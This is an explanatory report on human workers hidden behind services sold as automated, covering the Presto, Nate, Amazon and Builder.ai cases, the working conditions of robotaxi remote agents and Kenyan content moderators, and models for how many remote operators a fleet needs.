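Of four well-known cases, only Presto Automation's has ended in an official finding that the company misled investors about how much of the work people did. Its drive-through ordering system relied on people overseas. The founder of the shopping app Nate faces similar accusations and has pleaded not guilty. Amazon disputes a report about human reviewers behind its checkout-free shops, and the story that 700 engineers posed as Builder.ai's software is largely false.

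### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer securities, that the system eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates what companies tell investors, found this claim false.

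The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes the steps in taking a customer's order. Software turned the customer's speech into text. An agent, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and then software read a confirmation back to the customer. In the first version of Presto's own technology, agents entered every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed an agent for about 70% of orders.

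Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted an intervention only when restaurant staff stepped in, not when its own agents abroad did. Suppose agents enter 70 of 100 orders at one of the test restaurants, and restaurant staff step in on 5. Presto's definition gives a non-intervention rate of 95%, but at most 30 orders go through without a person, or none with the older version.

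The 95% was also too high by Presto's own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85%, and that only certain ones reached 95%.

Several executives had seen the problem, and one wrote in January 2023 that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto was still claiming in August that the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". It began to correct its filings that October, after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

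Until September 2022, all of Presto's commercial units ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, though Presto called it "our technology". The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help Hi Auto's system needed.

Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. After considering Presto's finances and cooperation, the SEC ordered it not to commit further violations. Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that the settlement was non-monetary. That month, Presto (2025) announced $18 million in new capital and continued as a private company.

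Presto has also introduced a "Pure AI" version, which uses no agents abroad and passes the orders it cannot handle straight to restaurant staff. For this version, a count of staff interventions would include all the human help.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate marketed an app that would buy a product from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In its *Complaint* (2025) against Saniger, the SEC alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were doing the work by hand.

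In February 2020, a prospective investor asked Saniger how often a person had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders at the time. The investor put in $4 million five weeks later. In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million that same month.

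The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure the test purchases went through. It alleges that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. If this is true, an investor who tried the app before investing would have seen the purchase go through without learning whether software or a person had made it.

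In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). They say he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret. Robotaxi companies also cite confidentiality when they withhold their intervention rates, but they acknowledge having remote staff.

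The prosecutors accept that Saniger acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so Nate was trying to automate. In the fall of 2021 it began using bots, which completed a significant portion of orders. These were simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. By then, according to the SEC, investors had paid for something more advanced. Nate raised more than $42 million before it closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of it.

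Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. No verdict or settlement appears to be public, so the account above remains an allegation.

### Amazon's 700 reviews

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers pick up what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors track what each person takes, and Amazon charges them afterward. In May 2023, The Information reported that as of mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India were labeling footage to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Few people noticed until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The story then spread in a distorted form, in which workers in India watched shoppers live.

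The best-known number from that report has also changed as it has been repeated. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives it as about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. Fewer than 700 of every 1,000 sales may have needed a person, because a sale could be reviewed more than once. If each doubtful sale received two reviews, for example, only 350 needed a person.

Amazon (2024) replied that its staff label video to train the system and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This addresses the rumor about live viewing, but The Information had reported that people labeled footage and double-checked transactions. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon executive and one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that people review some videos as part of producing receipts, particularly when the software's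 confidence is low. Another Amazon executive told Quartz that this happens in a "small minority" of cases. Neither executive would give a percentage.

Kumar thought 700 sounded high. He said Amazon had labeled a large share of the early transactions in its bigger stores to train the software, separately from producing the receipts. That is plausible, and it would make most of the reviews data labor, which should decline as the software learns. It doesn't explain the target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales as well, because that looks more like a limit on a running cost. The Information also reported that the team had struggled to control costs.

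Amazon has confirmed that people check some purchases, but nobody outside the company knows how many. No US agency appears to have accused it of misleading anyone about this. Before the first Amazon Go store opened to the public, Del Rey had reported that people worked behind the scenes, so their involvement was publicly known.

Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close its own Go and Fresh stores, but by then more than 360 locations owned by other businesses used Just Walk Out, up from about 140 in April 2024. That growth suggests that most sales no longer needed a person, but it doesn't prove it.

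### The 700 engineers at Builder.ai

Builder.ai sold custom-made apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company collapsed in 2025, news outlets reported that Natasha was actually 700 engineers in India. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then corrected it a week later in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*.

Former employees told the newsletter that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator, which used the GPT and Claude language models. Separately, 500 to 1,000 developers at outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere built apps for customers. Builder.ai had advertised this arrangement as early as 2021, when Natasha promised in its marketing that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's idea.

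The popular version also makes little practical sense. A developer might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request by hand, and customers would notice the delay. By 2024, a developer who had to answer faster would have used a language model, which the company could have done without the developer.

The evidence against the story is much better than the evidence for it. The former employees' word alone would not be enough, because they have careers to protect. But the marketing from 2021 predates the scandal, and the *Financial Times* traced the claim about 700 engineers to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting.

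Builder.ai may still have deceived its investors about its sales. The Pragmatic Engineer, citing the *Financial Times*, says the company cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million and was due to cut its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Xataka On's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI*, which repeats the story about the engineers, reports that a creditor seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving it unable to pay its employees.

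### Why a young company might start with people

Software that replaces manual work pays for itself only if the company uses it enough. Suppose a company pays a contractor $1 to complete each order by hand, and software that could handle 80% of the orders would cost $2 million to build. Recovering that money would take almost seven years at 1,000 orders a day, but only 50 days at 50,000. It makes sense to do the work by hand until the company has enough customers, especially since it does not yet know whether it will.

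People can also do work that the software has not learned. Nate's software had to find the right buttons on each shop's website without being blocked, according to The Information, as quoted by Gizmodo. A contractor can do this on an unfamiliar site on the first day, and a record of each purchase could help train the software. Presto's executives thought similarly, and one wrote in January 2022 that with humans in the loop, accuracy was "not a major concern".

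Investors face the risk that the manual stage never ends. If the company in the example charges $1.20 per order, it keeps 20 cents when a person does the work. If software handles 80% of orders at negligible running cost, the company keeps an average of $1 per order. An investor who wrongly believes the software already handles that share thinks each order is five times as profitable as it is.

### When does human help become a deception?

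A company that discloses its human help, as Builder.ai did with its "network of geeks", does not necessarily mislead anyone. Failing to disclose it is not automatically illegal either. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which Presto violated, forbids obtaining money in a securities sale through an untrue statement of a material fact or by omitting a material fact whose absence makes other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

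A private startup that tells investors only that it completes purchases quickly therefore probably doesn't have to disclose its call center. If it calls the purchases automated, it has to mention the people who make them. If an investor asks for the automation rate, as one did at Nate, and the founder gives a false figure, the founder has made a false statement rather than an omission.

A restaurant could truly have a non-intervention rate of 95% by Presto's definition. The SEC still considered the figure misleading because readers would take it to mean that hardly anyone had helped. One analyst who covered the stock had understood it that way until the company's disclosure in November 2023. So a company takes a legal risk if it publishes an intervention rate without saying whose interventions it counts, even if the arithmetic is correct.

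A company can violate Section 17(a)(2) through negligence, without intending to deceive anyone. In its case against Saniger, the SEC also alleges that he violated Rule 10b-5 knowingly or recklessly. The criminal charges against him require proof of intent.

Customers may care about different things from investors. Someone who bought sneakers through Nate presumably received them, but may not have wanted a stranger in a call center to handle their address and payment details. The actions against Presto and Saniger concern investors, and securities law does little for a customer who feels deceived.

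In August 2026, federal juries convicted two entrepreneurs over automation that prosecutors said did not exist or did not work as advertised. Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Block Bits, was convicted of a fraud that cost investors nearly $1 million, according to *Gaming Company Founder Convicted of Allegedly Defrauding Investors* (Faridi, 2026). He had falsely claimed that an automatic trading platform was running, Law360 reports in *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty in Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the other defendant, Brent Kovar, took about $24 million from at least 400 people for a business that supposedly used AI. Prosecutors called it a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors are paid with later investors' money.

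Neither case appears to have involved a hidden workforce, and no new US enforcement action over hidden human labor seems to have become public in 2026. If Saniger goes to trial, a jury will decide whether he committed fraud by calling a service automated when people did nearly all the work.

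## Who does this work, where, and on what terms?

Robotaxi companies mostly hire their remote agents in the United States, and several say they give agents regular breaks. Content moderators and data workers often work for outside contractors, sometimes in much poorer countries. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya say they earned about $2.20 an hour to watch killings and child abuse. The robotaxi companies have published almost nothing about pay, so it is hard to tell how much better off their agents are.

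### Shifts, breaks and tests for vehicle agents

The companies described their agents' working conditions to Senator Markey in the letters that open with Interiano's.

| Company | Where agents work | Who employs them | Shift | How the company judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Unspecified metrics |
| May Mobility | Michigan | May Mobility | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | Session records and live observation |
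| Motional | Nevada | Not stated | Not stated | Requests completed, and time to connect and resolve them |
| Nuro | United States | Not stated | Not stated | Unspecified monitoring |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Tesla | 8½ hours, including an hour of breaks | Random audits of past requests |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Outside vendors help oversee the Philippine agents; not stated for the US | 9 hours | Correctness and handling time |
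| Zoox | United States | Not stated | Not stated | Tests, audits and live supervision |

Markey's 14 questions covered licenses, drug tests and hours but not wages, and none of the companies stated what it pays. Aurora came closest, saying that its agents are eligible for an annual bonus, equity and benefits. Good pay data are also scarce for the Manila workers who help Telexistence's robots in Japanese shops.

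Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks, for an average of 42 hours a week. May Mobility's agents get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is less of a problem here, because the truck or car alerts an agent when it needs help. Twelve hours is still a long time to stay alert, particularly at night, and Aurora offers its agents time off for fatigue and lets them report it without punishment.

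The companies supervise this work closely. May Mobility records its agents' screens for whole shifts and dismisses people whose serious mistakes continue after coaching. Every three months, Waymo tests a random 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol. If each selection is independent, about nine in ten agents take at least one test a year. A Waymo agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning to live work.

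Remote agents are a small part of the workforce behind Waymo's cars. The company says its operations partners provide hundreds of jobs in each city, including jobs for mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare cars for passengers. A depot worker interviewed for *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) reported finding human feces and worse in the back seat.

### Should agents in the Philippines advise American cars?

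About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, where vendors oversee them under what Waymo calls its direct supervision. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the other six companies uses agents abroad.

Representative Buddy Carter wrote to the US Department of Transportation asking it to investigate the practice. He argues that foreign agents may not understand English, American road signs or traffic laws, and would not face the consequences of reckless decisions (Office of Buddy Carter, 2026). His one example is a fatal crash in California caused by a truck driver who was in the country illegally. That driver was at the wheel, on an American road where American police could make an arrest, so the case is weak evidence about remote agents in Manila.

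Waymo answered most of these points in its letter to Markey, dated a day after Carter's. Its Philippine agents must have upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale), a Philippine driver's license and a clean driving record. Waymo trains them in US road rules and retrains them every six months. It sends the most complex tasks only to its Event Response Team in the United States.

Markey's staff object that a foreign license is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road differ. How much this matters depends on the request. An agent can recognize an empty bag without knowing American law, but judging whether a car may pass a school bus requires that knowledge. The staff mention a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. They ask whether the agent had a US license but do not establish whether this was the case.

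A driver's license is a rough measure of how well an agent knows the rules of the road. Motional employs a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability but could know the rules as well as anyone. Waymo could answer the objection better by publishing its Philippine agents' scores on a US state's written driving test.

The security objection is that foreign law, rather than US data-protection rules, may govern what happens in an overseas center. Waymo replies that it encrypts the connection, bans personal devices from the operations floor, lets agents use only the tools they are certified for, and logs every interaction. Its cars can also reject unsafe advice. These measures would make it hard for a dishonest agent to cause a crash. If one did, US authorities could still pursue Waymo, though prosecuting the agent would be harder.

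Carter asked whether foreign staff can see or hear what happens inside the cars, and Waymo's letter leaves this unclear. Checking whether a car is occupied or clean presumably requires a view of the cabin. Waymo lists these checks among its simplest tasks and reserves only complex tasks for its US team, so staff in the Philippines may well do them. Motional, by contrast, says its agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car.

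Markey's staff also point to the network delay, which at the median is a tenth of a second longer from abroad than from Waymo's US centers. That difference would matter a great deal for remote driving, but much less when an agent takes several seconds to answer.

Waymo says it needs a mix of local and international centers to run its service around the clock and to cover for one another in an outage. It does not mention cost, though lower wages are an obvious attraction of hiring abroad. A shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Arizona runs from noon to 9 p.m. in Manila, so Philippine agents can cover the American night without working overnight themselves. But Arizona's 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. shift keeps them working from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m.

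### Do time targets make agents careless?

Waymo grades its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which can give an agent who wants good scores a reason to hurry at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 300 requests in a shift, at 30 seconds each, and spending ten more seconds checking each answer would prevent one mistake per shift. The extra checking would raise the agent's average handling time by a third, which a manager could see the same day. If reviewers check 2% of answers, they would catch the mistake only about once in 50 shifts.

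Waymo's instant decertification, by contrast, gives agents a reason to take their time, because a mistake that is discovered harms them far more than a slow week. Which pressure is stronger depends on the time target and the share of answers Waymo reviews, and Waymo has published neither.

It makes sense to measure how long agents take, because a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a lane, and a slow agent keeps other cars waiting. Tesla, however, mentions only audits of whether its agents took the right action. If Tesla and Waymo published their agents' error rates, comparing them might give some idea of whether timing agents leads to more errors, although the two groups do somewhat different work.

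Data workers in the United States complain about the same pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics, low wages, unpaid training and waiting for work among their problems. Moving jobs back to the United States would therefore not by itself fix their terms.

### Moderators in Nairobi

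Sama, an outsourcing company, ran a center in Nairobi where moderators reviewed posts for Facebook. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers in which former moderators say they earned $2.20 an hour, while people doing the same work in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Some say their medical cover was 50,000 Kenyan shillings (about $390), roughly a month's pay at the rate they allege.

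One moderator says nobody warned him at his interview about what he would see. On his first day, he watched militants torture and kill five men. He stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started, and says he is now "always sad and quick to anger".

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that a medic examined 140 of the moderators, whose court filings describe post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression. People who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it, so the filings cannot show how common these illnesses are among moderators. They are better evidence that the work can cause serious illness, particularly since the moderators describe material that would distress almost anyone. Meta and its contractors deny the claims and say they provided mental health professionals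 at the workplace.

Data labor can involve the same material. In August 2026, Muthoni reported a new suit by 30 former Sama workers, some of whom say they labeled sexual and violent video to train Meta's AI, including footage from its smart glasses. One says everything he saw on his first day was sexual, which was not in his job description. A schedule filed with the court shows a seven-hour day with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for "well-being". From January 2026, the day was 8 hours and 26 minutes with a 30-minute break.

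These workers and the attorneys whom AI developers pay up to $400 an hour both produce data for AI models, but they are at opposite ends of the market. An attorney can easily find other work and has little need to sue over the terms.

### Was Meta the employer?

No court has decided whether the Kenyan moderators' claims are true. Most of the argument so far has been about whether Meta has to answer them.

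| Case | Main complaint | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, Kenya, 2022 | Exploitation and psychological harm | Joined with the case below |
| 187 former moderators, Kenya, 2023 | Unlawful dismissal, forced labor, psychological harm | Witnesses summoned in April 2026; awaiting a hearing date |
| 30 former Sama workers, Kenya, 2026 | Confidentiality agreements and working conditions | Reported in August 2026 |
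| FIST union, Spain | Dismissal of 2,062 moderators as retaliation | Heard in September 2026; awaiting a decision |

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Sama laid off its Facebook moderators the following year, and a larger group sued over their dismissal. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023 when the moderators rejected an offer as too low (DW, *Kenya*, 2023). Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost on appeal in September 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the larger group's claim at $1.6 billion, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts it at 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million.

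The court postponed rulings due in February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). O'Hanlon had said in an affidavit that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators call these claims misleading. If Meta chose and monitored the people who moderated its posts, it looks much more like their employer than like Sama's customer.

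Meta made a similar argument in Barcelona, where its lawyer told a court that its relationship with the local company of Canada's Telus was "purely commercial". The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus dismissed 2,062 moderators there in 2025, after Meta ended its contract. More than half had already begun legal action because their pay depended on the language they worked in. A small union, FIST, says the layoffs were retaliation, while both companies gave economic reasons.

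The timing in both countries is weak evidence of retaliation, though it looks bad for Meta, because Meta has been cutting contractors and replacing moderators with AI in many places, including some with no lawsuits. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 more layoffs in Nairobi, again because Meta had ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama says it tried to keep the work. Whatever its motives, Meta can end thousands of jobs through contractors without dismissing anyone itself.

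Meta is defending employment claims, so it stresses its distance from the moderators. In its letter to Markey, Waymo instead stressed its direct supervision of the Philippine agents because it was answering a question about safety. Those agents could quote the letter if they sued over their conditions.

### How the work stays out of view

A company does not include its contractor's workers in its employee count, and it can refer a reporter who asks about their pay to the contractor. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, complains that workers end up pursuing the contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach. The group has called for compensation and tighter regulation (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

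Confidentiality agreements keep the workers quiet. The 30 former Sama workers say theirs had no end date, and an exit form bound them for five more years. In March 2026 a manager told staff not to talk to journalists about Sama or any client's work. Some secrecy protects the public, since moderators and labelers see people's private videos. But an agreement could forbid workers from describing a user's video and still let them talk about their own pay, hours and health.

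Distance makes all of this easier. Passengers can talk to a taxi driver but never meet the agent who helps a robotaxi. SOMO's *Kenya* contrasts Meta's workers in the country with Uber drivers, who organized and weakened the effect of the ride-hailing companies' lobbying. Regulators also tend to count the workers who serve their own public. The EU's moderator figures, for example, list reviewers of EU languages, so they leave out someone who reviews posts in Amharic.

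The host government may also be reluctant to look too closely. When moderators sued Sama, the company took the matter to Kenya's president, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). A government that hopes to attract outsourcing work has reason to listen, because a client like Meta can take its contracts elsewhere.

### The case for the jobs

A wage of $2.20 an hour comes to about $380 a month for full-time work. That is very low for an American but more than twice Kenya's legal minimum for a general laborer in Nairobi. Defenders of outsourcing argue that workers should compare these jobs with other local jobs they could get. By that comparison, even the wage the moderators complain about is not obviously bad.

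The lawsuits offer some support for this view. The larger Kenyan group sued partly because its members had lost their jobs, and FIST wants the Barcelona moderators rehired. People rarely go to court to get back a job that is worse than their alternatives. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found that US data workers value flexible and accessible work, despite their many complaints.

Remote work can also be physically safer. Agents in an office aren't exposed to road accidents while working, and someone in Manila can restock a Japanese shop without lifting crates in a refrigerated room. Aurora has retrained some of its commercial drivers as remote agents, and Motional's disabled agents work in an industry that would otherwise require them to drive. However, there are far fewer remote agent jobs than driving jobs that robotaxis may replace.

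The safety argument does not work for moderators, because the danger in their job is the material on the screen. Moving the work from Dublin or Barcelona to Nairobi exposes different people to that material, for less money and, if the moderators are right, with worse medical care. The wage argument also assumes that applicants knew what they were accepting. Someone who knew might reasonably take $380 a month to review violent videos, but the moderator who watched five killings on his first day says nobody had told him this was the job.

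## What does remote help cost, and how many operators does a fleet need?

Remote help probably costs Waymo between 3 and 9 cents a mile, a small part of the cost of running a robotaxi. The cost is low because cars in a large fleet rarely need help at the same moment, so thousands of them can share a few dozen agents. When many cars need help at once, as in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the agents fall behind, and people outside the company bear part of the burden.

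### A few cents a mile

In February 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty, according to Waymo's published mileage and staffing figures. Waymo does not disclose what it pays its agents. If an hour of an agent's time costs $30, including benefits, supervision and office space, remote help costs about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. At $10 an hour, which may be closer to the cost in the Philippines, it costs about 3 cents a mile, or 29 cents a ride. About half of the agents work there, so the average could be near 6 cents a mile.

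Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passengers, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the share is similar elsewhere, remote help costs between 6 and 17 cents per passenger mile.

Public estimates of the other costs are rough. Live in the Future, an undated blog, puts the cost of a Waymo car at 64 cents a mile: 20 cents for the vehicle, 17 each for maintenance and insurance, 6 for remote operations and 4 for electricity. The 6 cents matches the calculation above, but the blog is not a careful source. For Tesla, it divides one safety monitor's annual pay of $40,000 by 87,600 miles and gets 46 cents a mile. One person working 2,000 hours a year would have to average 44 mph to cover that distance. At 15 mph, it would take about three people and cost around $1.33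 a mile.

*Here at Last*, from the consulting firm BCG, describes a path to a cost of 80 cents per kilometer in the United States, or about $1.29 a mile, which companies have yet to reach. Remote help at 3 to 9 cents a mile would be 2% to 7% of that. BCG also estimates that starting commercial service in a new US city costs $15 million to $30 million. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock for a year costs about $18 million at $30 an hour, so Waymo may spend no more on remote agents for its whole fleet than on opening one city.

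The cost would be very different if each car needed its own agent. The table shows the cost of remote help at several staffing levels, assuming every vehicle averages about 7.9 miles an hour over the whole week, including time parked, as Waymo's do.

| Vehicles per agent | Example | Cost per mile at $30 an hour | Cost per mile at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent for every car | $3.78 | $1.26 |
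| 3 | China's former rule | $1.26 | 42 cents |
| 20 | Pony.ai, early 2025 | 19 cents | 6 cents |
| 43 | Waymo, February 2026 | 9 cents | 3 cents |
| 86 | Twice Waymo's ratio | 4 cents | 1.5 cents |

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported its ratio of cars to remote agents on an earnings call and aimed to reach 30 cars per agent by the end of 2025, according to Human Progress. At one agent per car, even the lower wage would use up nearly all of BCG's $1.29. A company could save money by paying agents only while cars are moving, but at 15 mph and $30 an hour, each agent would still cost $2 a mile. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) points out that with one operator per vehicle, the only saving over a driver in the car is the lower wage that outsourcing allows.

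Adding cars per agent saves the most when each agent has only a few. At the higher wage, going from one car per agent to 20 saves about $3.60 a mile, while doubling Waymo's present ratio would save only 4.4 cents. This lends some support to Kyle Vogt's remark that Cruise had little to gain from reducing its cars' need for help much further. But at four million miles a week, 4.4 cents a mile adds up to about $9 million a year.

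### Garicano's formula

Economists have a standard model of how many workers one expert can support. Luis Garicano proposed it in 2000 to explain why firms have layers of managers. Workers handle common problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Each worker meets one problem in each unit of time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, give the expert's time constraint, which leads to

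*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *F*)).

Here *n* is the largest number of workers the expert can support, *F* is the share of problems that workers can solve alone, and *h* is the fraction of a unit of time that the expert spends on each question.

Suppose a robotaxi meets one tricky situation a minute, its software handles 98% of them, and an agent spends 30 seconds on each of the rest. Then *h* is 0.5, 1 − *F* is 0.02, and one agent can support 100 cars. If the software improves to 99%, the agent can support 200. Improving from 50% to 51% would raise the number only from 4 to about 4.1, so a one-point gain adds far more cars per agent when the software is already good.

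No robotaxi company publishes *h* or *F*, but the formula depends only on *h* × (1 − *F*), the share of time a car occupies a person. Cruise put this at 2% to 4% in 2023, so a fully occupied assistant could have supported 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20.

The warehouse formula given earlier is a version of the same calculation, except that Garicano assumes *h* is below 1, so that answering a question takes less time than the worker's own task. A picking robot that spends 6 seconds on a pick and needs 15 seconds of help has an *h* of 2.5. If the worker were a person, the expert would do better to pick the items directly. With a robot, the arrangement can still make sense because the robot's time is cheap and it needs help with only a few picks.

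The model also suggests why the number of requests could fall faster than the cost of answering them. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that more capable workers ask harder questions and need more knowledgeable managers. If a car's software learns to handle empty bags and double-parked vans, the remaining questions may take longer or require better-paid staff. If requests halve but each takes twice as long, an agent can support no more cars than before. Waymo already has something like the model's layers, since it sends complex tasks to its Event Response Team in the United States.

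*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends the model to AI agents, programs that carry out a worker's tasks. Firms can run as many copies of an AI agent as they have computing power for, but each person who helps those copies has limited time. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many AI agents can get help, and the rest work without it.

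In this model, an expert who can solve every problem solves 1/*h* problems per unit of time, however good the AI is. A robotaxi agent who takes half a minute per request can therefore help two stuck cars a minute. As the software improves, it takes a larger fleet to produce those two requests. The agent's work stays just as valuable as long as there are enough cars to keep the agent busy, so the number of agents a company employs could keep growing if its fleet grows faster than the number of requests per car falls.

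The comparison with cars has limits. Ide and Talamàs write about office work such as drafting contracts, and treat robots as a separate technology. In their model, an AI agent that fails produces nothing and does no damage, but a robotaxi that fails may stop in front of an ambulance. Their equation also leaves the expert no idle time, which would work only if requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals.

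### How many spare agents does a fleet need?

Requests come at irregular times, so a company needs more agents than it would for the average workload alone. Suppose cars send 420 requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds. On average 3.5 agents are busy, but sometimes six or seven requests are open at once. If requests arrive independently, the number open typically varies by about the square root of the average. A common rule for call centers is therefore to staff for the average load plus a multiple of its square root. With a multiple of one, the company needs six agents for a load of 3.5 (3.5 + 1.9, rounded up) and 41 for a load of 35 (35 + 5.9, rounded up).

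The larger center has ten times the work but needs only about seven times the staff, 41 agents instead of six. Call-center planners use an equation called Erlang C to find the chance that a caller has to wait. It gives about 18% for the small center and 24% for the large one, with average waits of about two seconds and one second. The small center pays for 1.7 agents for each one who is busy, while the large center pays for under 1.2. A robotaxi company with a tenth of its rival's requests would pay nearly 50% more for each answer.

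This bears on the earlier estimate of how often Waymo's cars get help, which assumed that its 70 agents are busy half the time. If all 70 could answer any request, they could be busy almost 90% of the time and still answer within seconds. The upper limit would then be one request every 3.2 miles, rather than every 5.7. But not every agent can take every request, and demand varies over the day, so half remains a reasonable guess, though it could easily be too low.

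Goodall used Erlang C to estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, would be needed if automated systems did all the driving in the United States, with about 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment. This seems far too low because Goodall assumed that each vehicle would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. A disengagement happens when the test driver takes over or the software gives up control, but cars request remote help in many situations that would not count as disengagements.

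Five minutes of help in 397 hours of driving is about 0.02% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% at Cruise. At Cruise's rate, Goodall's method would give an estimate of roughly 1.8 million to 3.6 million operators. Today's cars may need much less help than Cruise's did, but probably not a hundred times less.

### When cars ask at the same time

The square-root rule works because requests are unrelated, so one car usually needs help while others are driving normally. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study what happens when requests come in batches. Their main example is a proposed system in which a car that expects trouble sends simulations of several possible situations to many people at once. They note other possible causes of batches, such as vehicles traveling close together.

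Daw and colleagues find that a center's staffing needs grow in direct proportion to the size of each batch of requests, but more slowly than the number of batches. A center that plans as if the requests arrived separately will always have too few staff.

By their formula for the size of the fluctuations, the center with an average load of 35 needs 41 agents when requests arrive separately. If the same requests arrive ten at a time, the typical fluctuation rises from about 6 to about 14, and the center needs 49 agents. With batches of 100 it would need about 77, though the approximation is less reliable for such large batches.

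Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote centers need far fewer people than cars with a safety driver on board. But they too rely on disengagement reports, including a rate of one disengagement per 5,205 miles for Cruise. According to Cruise, its cars opened remote sessions more than a thousand times as often in 2023. The finding about batches does not depend on these rates.

An emergency can push demand above what the whole staff can handle. Seventy agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 8,400 an hour. If 12,600 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 4,200 every hour. A request made an hour after the surge begins has 4,200 others ahead of it and waits 30 minutes. If demand then falls to its usual level of, say, 4,200 an hour, the agents need another hour to clear the backlog.

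This example is too pessimistic in one respect. A car waiting for an answer normally doesn't need to send a second request, so the backlog cannot grow much larger than the fleet. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars requested help at once, 70 available agents would get to the last request in about 21 minutes.

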